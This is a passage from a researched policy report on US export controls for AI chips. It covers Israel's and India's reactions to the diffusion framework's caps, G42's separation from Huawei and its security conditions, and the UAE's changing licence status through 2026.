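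A few Israelis thought the rule might do little harm. A commentator in The Jerusalem Post argued that it could even suit Israel, because the country is strong in chip design but a poor place for enormous GPU farms. However, some Israeli companies are now planning such farms.

### Why was Israel in Tier 2?

BIS gave no reason specific to Israel for leaving it out of the top tier, and PISM called the omission questionable. The Israeli press usually attributes it to Israel's lack of adequate laws to stop sensitive technology from reaching China.

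The United States had been asking for such laws since 2021. The Israeli government of the time began a process called Trusted Technologies, in which Israel would consider ways to prevent leaks and the two countries would set up a forum on strategic technology. They signed a memorandum of understanding, but the government fell in 2022 before they could sign a full agreement, and the next government did not treat the matter as a priority, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. Orit Farkash Hacohen, who had helped start the process as science minister, chaired the 2025 committee session on the consequences.

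The economy ministry's response supports this explanation. The ministry said it was developing "legislative tools that will meet current US standards", which comes close to admitting that Israel's existing laws did not. Farkash Hacohen also thought the classification showed that the US did not fully trust Israel's cybersecurity. That could also be true, since the Framework was meant to protect model weights from theft.

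The China explanation fits other Tier 2 countries less well than it fits Israel, which had let a Chinese state-owned company operate a new port terminal in Haifa despite American objections. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* says that Tier 2 countries in general, including Poland and India, did not regulate exports to China and allowed Chinese investment in critical infrastructure. But Poland applies the same EU export regulation as Germany, and India has required government approval for Chinese investments since 2020. BIS may have kept Israel out of Tier 1 because of weak controls without applying that test to every country.

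### Netanyahu's request and the outcome

In Washington in February 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, to exempt Israel from the chip limits. Lutnick made no promises. A senior Trump administration official said, "We can't start making exceptions right now because this is national security". Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025), which reported the exchange, described the immediate damage as mostly to Israel's reputation.

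Netanyahu nevertheless said the administration was planning to remove Israel from the restricted list. Globes' sources expected the US to demand laws against technology leaks first, and thought it might include the chips in a wider Middle East agreement.

When the administration dropped the Framework in May, Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich said the change would help Israel remain a key economic partner of the US, according to Israel National News. Others were less optimistic, since the administration had talked about replacing the tiers with bilateral deals and Israel was low on its list of priorities. In the existing talks, the US wanted Israel to extend its export controls to more technology companies so that they could not sell certain products to China. It also wanted closer supervision of Chinese investment. Globes reported that Israel was ready to compromise on export controls immediately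 but that the Americans were slow to respond.

The pessimists were wrong about chip access. No general system of bilateral quotas replaced the Framework, and BIS did not enforce the Framework's licence requirement for Israel. Israel was exempt from the older 2023 requirement because it was in Country Group A:6, so ordinary Israeli buyers did not need licences after May 2025. The November 2026 rule formally restored those terms. Only the worldwide limits on Chinese-owned buyers and on data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale still apply in Israel.

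Israel thus regained its access without first passing the laws Washington wanted, though it has been working on them since. Israeli law firm Shibolet's *Q1 2026 International Trade Regulation Update* (2026) covers a new bill on dual-use exports. The bill is at least in the area where the US had demanded changes, although its timing suggests that chip access was not the only reason for it.

### How Israelis received the UAE's promotion

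In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a more favoured group than Israel's. Despite this, Israeli press coverage was calm. NEWSru.co.il's *США расширили ОАЭ доступ к передовым технологиям* (2026) noted that the UAE was the first Arab country to receive the status and did not compare it with Israel. Maariv's *טראמפ לא שכח לאיחוד האמירויות* described the access as unprecedented and presented it as a reward for military help against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* quoted American critics of the decision but no Israeli ones. No Israeli minister appears to have objected publicly.

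The practical reason may be that Israel's access to chips was no worse than the UAE's. The Emirati exemption covers the government, approved Emirati companies and certain American firms, while an ordinary Israeli company needs no special approval. Group A:5 has other advantages, including easier access to some military and space technology. But within the UAE, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* limits one of the main benefits, a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, to approved entities.

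Israel may still want the same status as the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) predicts that Israel will ask for a similar arrangement and doubts that the US can keep favouring the UAE over Israel and Saudi Arabia. If Israel does ask, it will probably be seeking defence goods and prestige more than GPUs.

### 200,000 GPUs for Israel

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that its partners Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI would install more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel, in stages through 2030. They will use Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and newer Rubin chips. Customers will be able to train large models on them and run existing ones.

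Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) estimates that the expansion will cost $25–30 billion and need 450–500 megawatts of power. It also estimates that the number of GPUs for local AI work will rise about 20-fold, which implies that Israel has roughly 10,000 now. About half of the new chips will go to SDS, an Israeli company owned by Yossi Sheinfeld, including 30,240 Rubin chips in 2027. In January 2025, Globes had listed Sheinfeld's planned server farm among the projects that the Framework might obstruct.

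The table compares these numbers with the cap, which would have applied to imports from 2025 through 2027. It counts every new chip as a B200, worth about 2.3 H100s. Rubin chips are faster, so the figures for new installations are minimums. The existing chips could be from different generations.

| Computing in Israel | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Share of the 50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National supercomputer planned in January 2025 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,300 | 2–5% |
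| Installed for local AI work, November 2026 | about 10,000 | 10,000–23,000 | 20–46% |
| SDS deliveries planned for 2027 | 30,240 | at least 69,000 | at least 138% |
| Nvidia partners' whole plan, through 2030 | 200,000 | at least 456,000 | at least 910% |

Israel's position therefore differed from Poland's. The cap would have left room for everything Israel had installed by late 2026, but one company's deliveries for 2027 would have exceeded the whole country's allocation. The Framework's exceptions for approved companies might still have allowed much of the plan. Crusoe (American), Nebius (Dutch) and Highrise (Canadian) could have applied for the status reserved for Tier 1 companies, while SDS would have had to apply as an Israeli company. All four would have had to pass American vetting, and the three foreign companies would also have faced the 7% limit on computing power in any one Tier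 2 country.

The most immediate obstacle is electricity. Israel's regulator stopped issuing electricity licences to data-centre developers in July 2026 and had not resumed when Nvidia made its announcement. SDS has asked for grid connections of 180 to 875 megawatts at each of four sites, but Globes expects it to build at only one or two. Some of the 200,000 planned GPUs may arrive late or go elsewhere.

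Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) covers the plan for Israel alongside Washington's approval of 300,000 chips for Qatar a week earlier. The two differ because Qatar needed that approval, while Israel's ordinary buyers can import as many chips as Nvidia will sell them.

There is no public evidence that the dispute made Israel turn to Chinese chip suppliers. The defence ministry reacted by buying American chips sooner, and the government negotiated over tighter controls on exports to China. Israel's military depends on American weapons and software, so Chinese chips would have been a strange choice, and using them would have strengthened the suspicion that probably led the US to put Israel in Tier 2.

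### India's quieter objection

The Indian government does not appear to have protested formally in public, as Poland and the European Commission did. Seventeen days after the Framework's release, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, announced that researchers and companies would be able to use more than 18,000 GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The ministry's press release, MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), promoted the GPUs as affordable computing for Indian developers. The announcement suggests that the government did not expect to run out of chips that year.

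Critics worried more about later years and about relations with Washington. Hsiao, writing for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES Asia, reported concern about how the limits would affect a strengthening US–India relationship while India was also keeping its ties with Russia.

The clearest account of India's complaint comes from a discussion at an April 2025 technology summit hosted by the think tank Carnegie India and India's foreign ministry. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the predominant view in India was that the rule would make it harder for American companies to build AI infrastructure and develop models there. That February, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had launched TRUST, a technology partnership meant to encourage both. An executive from an American chip company said in the discussion that growing demand would soon take India past the 50,000-GPU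 cap.

Indian readers had trouble finding out that the cap was 50,000 GPUs over three years. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* described it as 50,000 a year. Hsiao gave India's limit as 320,000 over two years, which was the ceiling for a single approved company. Depending on which they read, Indians could think the limit was three or six times as high as it was.

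### Would the cap have limited India?

The IndiaAI Mission alone would probably have stayed below the cap. It began with a target of about 10,000 GPUs, offered more than 18,000 in January 2025 and later passed 34,000, according to MeitY. Even if all 34,000 had been as powerful as an H100, they would have used 68% of India's allocation. The real share would have been smaller because some of them were already in India and some orders could have used the exemption for small buyers.

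The government invited cloud companies to bid rather than buying all these GPUs itself, then offered the companies' chips to Indian users at low hourly prices. This spread the hardware among several companies, and the Framework's small-buyer exemption applied to each buyer separately.

Private plans were much larger. In January 2025, press reports said that Reliance Industries, one of India's largest companies, was planning a data centre in Jamnagar with an eventual capacity of 3,000 megawatts. The 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap would need about 80 megawatts. Reliance could have applied for approved status, which allowed 320,000 H100s, but even those would need only about 500 megawatts. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) points out that 320,000 H100s were enough for a cluster three times the size of xAI's in Memphis. That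 would have been ample for training an Indian model in 2025, but it would have used only about a sixth of Jamnagar's planned capacity.

Reliance was not going to fill the site by the end of 2027, so the cap's direct effect might have been small. But a company planning a data centre of that size has to sign contracts for land and power years in advance, and nobody knew what the US would allow after 2027. American companies faced a different problem, the Framework's 7% limit. It would have applied to a project like the $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam that Google announced in October 2025, after the US had stopped enforcing the Framework.

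India also had the strongest case against giving every country the same cap, because its allocation per person was less than a hundredth of Israel's. A cap that was ample for a small country could therefore constrain India much sooner, at least once Indians started using AI in large numbers.

### Why did India's favoured status not help?

India had been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, two years after the US declared it a major defence partner. Others wanted the same status. Emirati officials seeking better terms in 2026 looked to India as an example, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

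The Framework did not assign tiers by that status. Group A:5 had 37 members when India joined, and BIS put 20 of them in Tier 2, including Poland, Switzerland and Turkey. Membership in the group reflected a judgement about trade in a wide range of sensitive goods. For the tiers, BIS made a new, narrower judgement about AI chips, using the criteria of diversion and compatible technology ecosystems described earlier. India was therefore demoted, but so were the other members placed in Tier 2.

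India's ties to Russia may also have counted against it. The two countries have close military ties, and India bought large amounts of Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned more than a dozen Indian companies that it accused of supplying Russia's war effort. An American official worried about diversion would have had reason to notice this, though BIS never said that it influenced the tiers. Tier 2 also included both Turkey, which had similar trade with Russia, and Portugal, which did not.

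Indian buyers have again been able to import the chips without licences since May 2025, and the November 2026 rule did not change that.

### Pax Silica and the trade framework

India's exclusion from Pax Silica bothered the country's opposition more than the chip cap had. The United States launched the group in December 2025 so that member countries could cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. Israel was an early member, but India was not. The opposition Congress party blamed worsening relations between Modi and Trump. This was plausible, because in August the US had imposed 50% tariffs on many Indian goods, including 25 percentage points as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

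India's relations with the United States improved early in 2026. In February the two governments announced a framework for a trade deal and said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other data-centre equipment. The announcement included no promise of a specific number of chips for India or a permanent exemption from licences. Later that month, India joined Pax Silica at the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi.

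India has since taken part in the group's work. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India took part in a broader initiative in June. On 15 November, India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, and they plan working groups on subjects such as innovation policy and resilience.

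Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) notes that the declaration gives India no automatic access to controlled technology. Singapore's experience is a stronger warning, because it signed the same declaration on 15 November and four days later the US began requiring licences for its AI chips.

The group also puts India in an awkward position with China. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* presents the agreement as a way to counter Chinese competition, although the declaration does not name China. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) calls India's membership a dilemma because Indian industry depends on Chinese inputs such as rare-earth magnets. Membership does not remove that dependence, and China, like the United States, can restrict exports.

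### Chinese chips or Indian ones?

There is no public evidence that the cap led India to seek Chinese AI chips, and India would be one of the least likely countries to do so. Twenty Indian soldiers died fighting Chinese troops on the countries' disputed border in 2020. India also banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, tightened its rules on Chinese investment and left Huawei out of its 5G trials. It is therefore unlikely to want Huawei's chips in a national AI system.

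India has been more relaxed about Chinese software it can run itself. In January 2025, soon after the Framework, Vaishnaw said Indian servers would host a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's recent release of a cheap and very capable open-weight model is a more obvious reason for this than the Framework, since the model also attracted users in countries with no chip limits.

India has shown more interest in making its own chips. In March 2025, seven weeks after the Framework's release, the government said it aimed to develop an Indian GPU within three to five years and reduce reliance on imports, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Revolution* (2025). The cap may have made that goal more urgent, but India had started a national semiconductor programme in 2021 and has wanted independence in computing since at least the 1980s, when the US restricted its access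 to supercomputers.

Designing its own GPU would not soon free India from US rules. The large chip factory that Tata is building in Gujarat is designed for 28-nanometre and older processes, several generations behind the one used for the H100. A competitive Indian design would probably have to be made in Taiwan, so it would still be subject to US export controls. For now, the government is responding to a shortage of AI hardware by obtaining more foreign GPUs. When members of parliament asked in February 2025 what it was doing about AI hardware, it listed the IndiaAI Mission first, according to Rajya Sabha (2025), the record of the upper house.

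## What security conditions were attached to G42?

Poland, Israel and India objected to a cap that never took effect, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) already needed US licences for AI chips, and its main buyer, G42, had close ties to Huawei. To get the chips, G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers and accepted security conditions from Microsoft and the US government. Only the outlines of those conditions are public.

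### Who controls G42?

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Its subsidiary Khazna builds data centres, Core42 sells cloud computing, and other subsidiaries work in health care and space. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) identifies Tahnoon as the majority shareholder, citing a 2022 securities filing. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own smaller stakes.

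The official responsible for Emirati national security controls G42, the company that worried Washington. As G42's chairman, he can get the government to support its promises, which makes them more credible in one way. But if chips or data leaked from G42, an Emirati investigation would hardly be independent.

### What did US officials allege?

In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Huawei, which is under US sanctions, had supplied G42's technology infrastructure and that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to cut the connection. Fortune's (2023) summary of the report added that G42 was also working with Microsoft and OpenAI. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had raised G42's Chinese ties with Tahnoon in person. According to The Decoder, American officials feared that G42 could pass US technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government.

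In 2023 the CIA also sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the US could trust G42 with advanced technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says he examined G42's leadership, partnerships and security practices.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) made more detailed accusations in a letter to the Commerce Department. Its Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked the department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, which would have cut them off from most American technology. He said G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and human rights abuses. Peng had also held leadership positions at a subsidiary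 of DarkMatter, an Emirati maker of spyware. Gallagher also objected to G42's relationship with BGI, a Chinese genetics company with subsidiaries already on the Entity List, and warned that Huawei might use G42 to get access to American hardware and cloud services.

Gallagher's letter describes connections and risks but does not identify any American chip that G42 passed to China. BIS does not appear to have put G42 on the list.

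A more specific allegation became public in October 2025. According to a Financial Times report cited by Middle East Eye, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025) identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17, which reportedly have greater ranges than some American equivalents. The Financial Times report relies on unnamed sources. If true, the allegation helps explain why US officials were so suspicious of G42. It does not show that G42 broke its promises, because the alleged transfer happened before G42 made them.

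### G42 picks a side

G42 responded publicly in December 2023, when Peng told the Financial Times that the company would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. He said that "for better or worse" a commercial company in G42's position had to choose, and that "we cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

G42 had already begun selling its Chinese investments. A senior representative later said it had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor that November. xFusion, a server maker, and Honor, a phone brand, are former Huawei businesses.

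Gannon had gradually become a channel through which Emirati officials learned what G42 would have to change to satisfy Washington, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary. So the United States negotiated many of the conditions informally before anyone wrote them into a contract or a licence.

### The Microsoft agreement

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

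The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between Microsoft and G42, although both governments had a say in it. The companies promised to obey US export law, raise their security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint compliance committee is meant to review their progress every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in the Emirati courts.

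Press accounts often treat the removal of Huawei equipment and the sale of Chinese investments as terms of this deal. Chavez describes them as voluntary corporate decisions that went beyond the agreement. G42 acted under heavy American pressure, so "voluntary" overstates its freedom, but whether these steps were terms of the deal could matter legally. If they were not, Microsoft might have no right to penalise G42 for installing Huawei servers in a building that Microsoft did not use.

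Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported. Some in Congress were less satisfied. In July 2024, the chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, asked for a classified briefing on G42, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Microsoft then changed parts of the deal so that it would lease certain sensitive AI products to G42 rather than transfer them, which presumably makes it easier for Microsoft to take the technology back.

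Later in 2024, the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. The licence restricted who could use the chips and how, including specific limits concerning China.

The assurance agreement appears to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres. At the time, G42 and Khazna were building three centres for Microsoft, totalling 160 megawatts. G42 executives hoped to eventually have about 5,000 megawatts in the UAE, so the agreement would have covered only around 3% of that capacity unless Microsoft used more of it.

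### What was each control for?

The fullest public account of the controls is CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which describes a research trip to the UAE in late 2024. The research group interviewed officials and executives, toured a 21-megawatt data centre and saw G42 documents that list the controls. The group found nothing to contradict G42's claims but could not fully verify them. The UAE government paid some of the group's travel costs but did not fund the research or have any input into the report's content before publication.

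#### Customer screening

G42 agreed to verify its customers' identities and turn away Chinese customers. It also promised to screen customers and business partners against the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's list of foreign parties subject to export restrictions. The main risk is remote access by Chinese developers.

Checking customers against the US list could catch a sanctioned company from Russia or Iran, while the ban on Chinese customers should also stop a Beijing start-up unknown to US agencies. Neither check would easily catch an intermediary in a third country that hides its Chinese client. In its documents, G42 promises to pay particular attention to customers who train frontier models, which is sensible because they need the most computing power.

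#### Physical security

Guards and restricted entry to the buildings make it harder to steal chips or tamper with them. G42's list also includes "conformity inspections", which the US requires under its export licences. Inspectors can compare the number of chips in a building with the shipping records, so diversion of hardware is probably the easiest US concern to check, though a count does not show who is using the chips.

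#### Limits on staff and remote users

Someone with administrator rights could open an account for an outsider or copy files without touching a chip. G42 says it screens its staff and strictly controls who has authorisation. Chavez expected the licences for the larger chip sales under discussion in 2025 to prohibit Chinese personnel as well as Chinese technology.

G42 owns the buildings and infrastructure of the data centres Microsoft uses, but Microsoft runs the cloud software that customers log in to. This additional safeguard should make it harder for a G42 employee to give someone unauthorised access.

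The Microsoft deal also reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. These terms address a risk from the Emirati state rather than from China. The company DarkMatter helped the state spy on journalists and activists, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019.

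#### Protection of model weights

Microsoft said it had considered a "vault within a vault", which would physically and digitally separate the advanced chips and model weights from the rest of the data centre. An intruder who got into the building or the ordinary network would still have to break into the inner area. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built it.

The data centres also reportedly use military-grade encryption, but the CSIS report questions whether normal commercial security can stop a government's hackers. It cites research by RAND, an American think tank, which found that protecting valuable model weights requires much better security than AI and cloud companies currently have, even in the United States. G42 could therefore match its American competitors' security and still be an easy target for Chinese intelligence.

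#### Audits and reporting

US Defense Department contractors reportedly test the Microsoft-operated data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit. G42 also says it has adopted more than 100 security and privacy controls from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. Many of these controls are routine for a large cloud company, and their value depends on technical details that G42 has not made public.

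According to G42's documents, the company must keep records, monitor its computers' security and tell BIS if it fails to comply with its licences. These requirements help the US government find out about a breach in time to act. They work best if G42 reports its failures honestly, so independent audits matter.

#### Tracking the chips

In early 2026, G42 announced an additional system that would verify the location of its American chips and continuously track their use. G42 calls it a "common operating picture" and wants other countries in Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, to copy it. Location checks would help detect diversion. The company also plans "token-level" tracking, apparently meaning a record of the small pieces of text that models process. Such a record might reveal an unexpectedly large workload, but G42 would still need good customer screening to know who was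 behind it.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. He also praised it at a congressional hearing that February. But the plan was still at an early stage in April, when the State Department said G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

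### The November 2025 licences

The Microsoft deal gave G42 a role in running American chips, but G42 also wanted to own them. In October 2025, the Trump administration reportedly left G42 out when it approved Nvidia exports to a small group of companies in the UAE. A spokesperson told Semafor that G42's "gold-standard" security made it a safe owner (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025).

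The following month, the US approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS will monitor compliance. It does not list the requirements, and BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, so some details may have been unsettled at the time.

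G42 said it would keep the chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and technical controls for American hardware. The environment combines access controls, staff screening and continuous logging with separation from G42's other systems. G42 describes it as "approved" under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines in Dubai Eye 103.8's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, but the Commerce Department's statement does not mention it. The State Department acknowledged in April 2026 that the environment was already operating, which gives some support to G42's account, but did not say that it had passed an inspection.

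| Terms | What they cover | Is the text public? | Who can act on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, April 2024 | Azure systems that Microsoft operates in G42 data centres | No | Microsoft, through arbitration in London |
| Licence for a Microsoft-operated facility, 2024 | Chips in that facility | No | BIS |
| G42's licence, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 itself | No | BIS |
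| Regulated Technology Environment | American chips that G42 runs under US export rules | General description only | G42, and BIS where a licence requires the controls |

US law generally keeps individual export licences confidential, not just G42's. The public still does not know how often Americans may inspect the data centres, what G42 has to report, or how serious a breach must be for BIS to stop the shipments. Just Security says the licences contained limits on Chinese remote users, but those limits are also unpublished.

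In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman called the requirements a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish them so that other buyers would know what they needed to build. He also argued that the government should set a timetable for deliveries. He supports the chip sales, so he is asking for more predictable rules rather than stricter ones.

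Washington had a more standardised option, the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, but by the autumn of 2025 no Gulf company appeared to have used it. Chavez suggests that the programme may have been too demanding, or that governments preferred custom terms for strategic projects. Custom terms can fit a particular company's risks, but the next applicant doesn't know what terms to expect.

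### What did the Emiratis object to?

Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they accepted the US government's reasons for controlling AI chips. One said the US could not be expected to "shoot itself in the foot". A G42 executive called the company "just collateral damage" in the US rivalry with China, and supported letting the US keep the newest chips to itself for about six months.

They objected more to how the US applied the controls. One official said it was unfair for the UAE to be "grouped with our crazy neighbors" in Country Group D:4, the missile-technology group, which also included Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. He pointed to the UAE's work with the US on nuclear power and space. The UAE had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the US in 2009 and was due to build an airlock for NASA's planned lunar station.

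Officials also said they did not know how to earn a better classification. The US told individual companies what to change but gave the country no equivalent list. This made the government reluctant to cut further ties with China, since it could not tell what it would get in return. "As a partner we need stability," one official said. Polish officials had a similar complaint about the tiers.

A G42 executive said that complying with the conditions had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors. He wanted the US to apply the same standards worldwide. There is no public figure for these losses, and G42 had an interest in cheaper rules, but screening and monitoring plausibly put off some customers.

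#### Delay

G42 waited longer than it had expected for its chips. It received its licence six months after President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced an AI partnership. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of unknown size had arrived by July 2026 and describes growing frustration among Emirati leaders.

Huawei tried to benefit from the earlier delays. An official in the Emirati foreign ministry described heavy Chinese pressure on the government, and a senior Microsoft representative said Huawei was using the slow approvals "to the extreme" to win customers back. Microsoft was waiting for licences of its own, which gave it a reason to emphasise the danger. But Huawei was at least spending money on the effort, and in October 2024 it was a top sponsor of GITEX, Dubai's big technology fair.

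#### Sovereignty and having to choose

UAE officials were willing to choose the United States in AI, but did not want to do so in the rest of the economy. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with about $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. One government strategist said policymakers considered a complete break with China "anathema". Another official called "decoupling" the right word for sensitive technology, provided it stayed in an "isolated part of our economy".

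Emirati concerns about sovereignty are clearer from G42's plans than from open complaints. Emirati law requires health data to stay in the country unless the government makes an exception, and G42 wanted local data centres partly for that reason. Core42's software encrypts data on Azure so that a foreign government cannot read it, even if it uses American law to obtain the data from Microsoft. The encryption protects Emirati patients, but it could also make it harder for an American inspector to see what a customer is doing.

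The UAE also wanted to avoid depending on a single American supplier. G42 was buying chips from the American companies Cerebras and Qualcomm and writing software that would work on several kinds of hardware. This made G42 less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on the US government, which controls exports of all those chips. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president, said the UAE was using American technology while building AI platforms "that we control, we own".

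### Why accept the terms?

Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS group that they were willing to give up Chinese AI technology mainly because they thought American technology was better. China could not supply comparable chips in the quantities G42 wanted. The UAE's commitment therefore seems to depend partly on the US keeping its lead, and the group warns that the Emirati government might turn back to Chinese companies if that lead disappeared.

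G42 also expected to make money from being trustworthy. It planned to build data centres for Microsoft in Africa and elsewhere, starting in Kenya. The UAE has money to invest and good relations with many developing countries, and Microsoft has the cloud services. Huawei equipment in the same network would have put that business at risk.

The Emirati government presents the relationship as an exchange between partners. The UAE's ambassador in Washington linked the November approval to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). Peng likewise said G42 would match in the US what it built in the UAE. In this account, the security conditions are part of a bargain that also gives the UAE some influence in Washington.

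### Did the conditions work?

The security conditions led G42 to remove at least much of the Chinese equipment from its data centres. G42 says it scrapped hardware worth $1.7–2 billion, including Huawei's, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. The dollar figure may overstate G42's loss, because one of its representatives admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a significant part of its value. Microsoft's staff were also not neutral witnesses, because the company had a large investment to defend. Still, G42 is unlikely to have removed that much working equipment just to create a false impression, given the expense.

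The sale of the Chinese investments is less impressive. By February 2024, G42's investment arm said it had sold all its holdings in China. In July, Bloomberg reported that they had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon also oversees. The transfer may have helped if the US wanted G42's managers to stop dealing with Chinese companies, but it did very little if the aim was to end Tahnoon's financial interest in them.

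Other Emirati companies kept working with Huawei. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed a memorandum with it in February 2024 on energy-efficient networks and data centres. CSIS notes that e& owned 40% of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's data centres, while G42 owned the other 60%. A promise from G42 alone therefore gave little assurance about the UAE as a whole, though these ties do not show that Microsoft's data centres contained Huawei equipment.

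China's reaction was also odd, because it made no public complaint about G42 even though it has retaliated when other countries have removed Chinese technology. The CSIS paper raises the possibility that the two governments had a quiet understanding. China may equally have decided that a public dispute would endanger its much larger trade with the UAE.

Reports of ties between G42 and Huawei continued to worry US officials after the break. Just Security suggests that these reports may explain why the State Department still hinted at concerns about technology transfers in 2026. The most serious public allegation, about the missiles, concerns events in 2022. No public report appears to document G42 diverting a licensed American chip to China, or letting a Chinese customer use one, since it accepted the conditions. That is mildly reassuring, but few outsiders would be able to detect such a violation.

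#### Limits of US inspection

BIS keeps an Export Control Officer presence in the UAE and works with the Emirati authorities, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). However, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported in July that the agency's chief considered enforcement understaffed.

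Data centres in the UAE are under Emirati jurisdiction unless the two governments agree otherwise, so American inspectors rely on rights in licences and contracts. The strongest penalty, stopping further chip exports, might do little about chips that have already arrived, and it would hurt the American companies using the same data centres. Chavez points out that no single US agency monitors how American AI technology is used abroad. He also worries that an operator could add a few thousand chips and another building at a time until the site is very different from the one Washington reviewed.

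In July 2026 the US gave up one of its main tools by letting G42 import chips without a licence. According to Just Security, this removed the security conditions in the earlier licences, including the limits on Chinese remote access. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees with critics and argues that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

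Some constraints remain. BIS says its rules on prohibited users and uses still apply to approved companies, and G42 and Core42 must seek approval again if they do not become US companies by 6 April 2027. The July rule also did not cancel Microsoft's contract with G42. The November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers applies worldwide, so it probably restores part of the limit on remote access, but only above a threshold of about 760 H100s. Below that threshold, keeping Chinese customers out may depend largely on G42's own screening.

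## How did the Gulf states' terms change in 2025 and 2026?

At the start of 2025, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were all in Country Group D:4, so they needed a US licence for advanced AI chips. By December 2026, the UAE's G42 could import as many chips as it could buy, at least until April 2027, while Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, had approval for 35,000. Qatar had just signed a deal for up to 300,000.

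### The May 2025 framework

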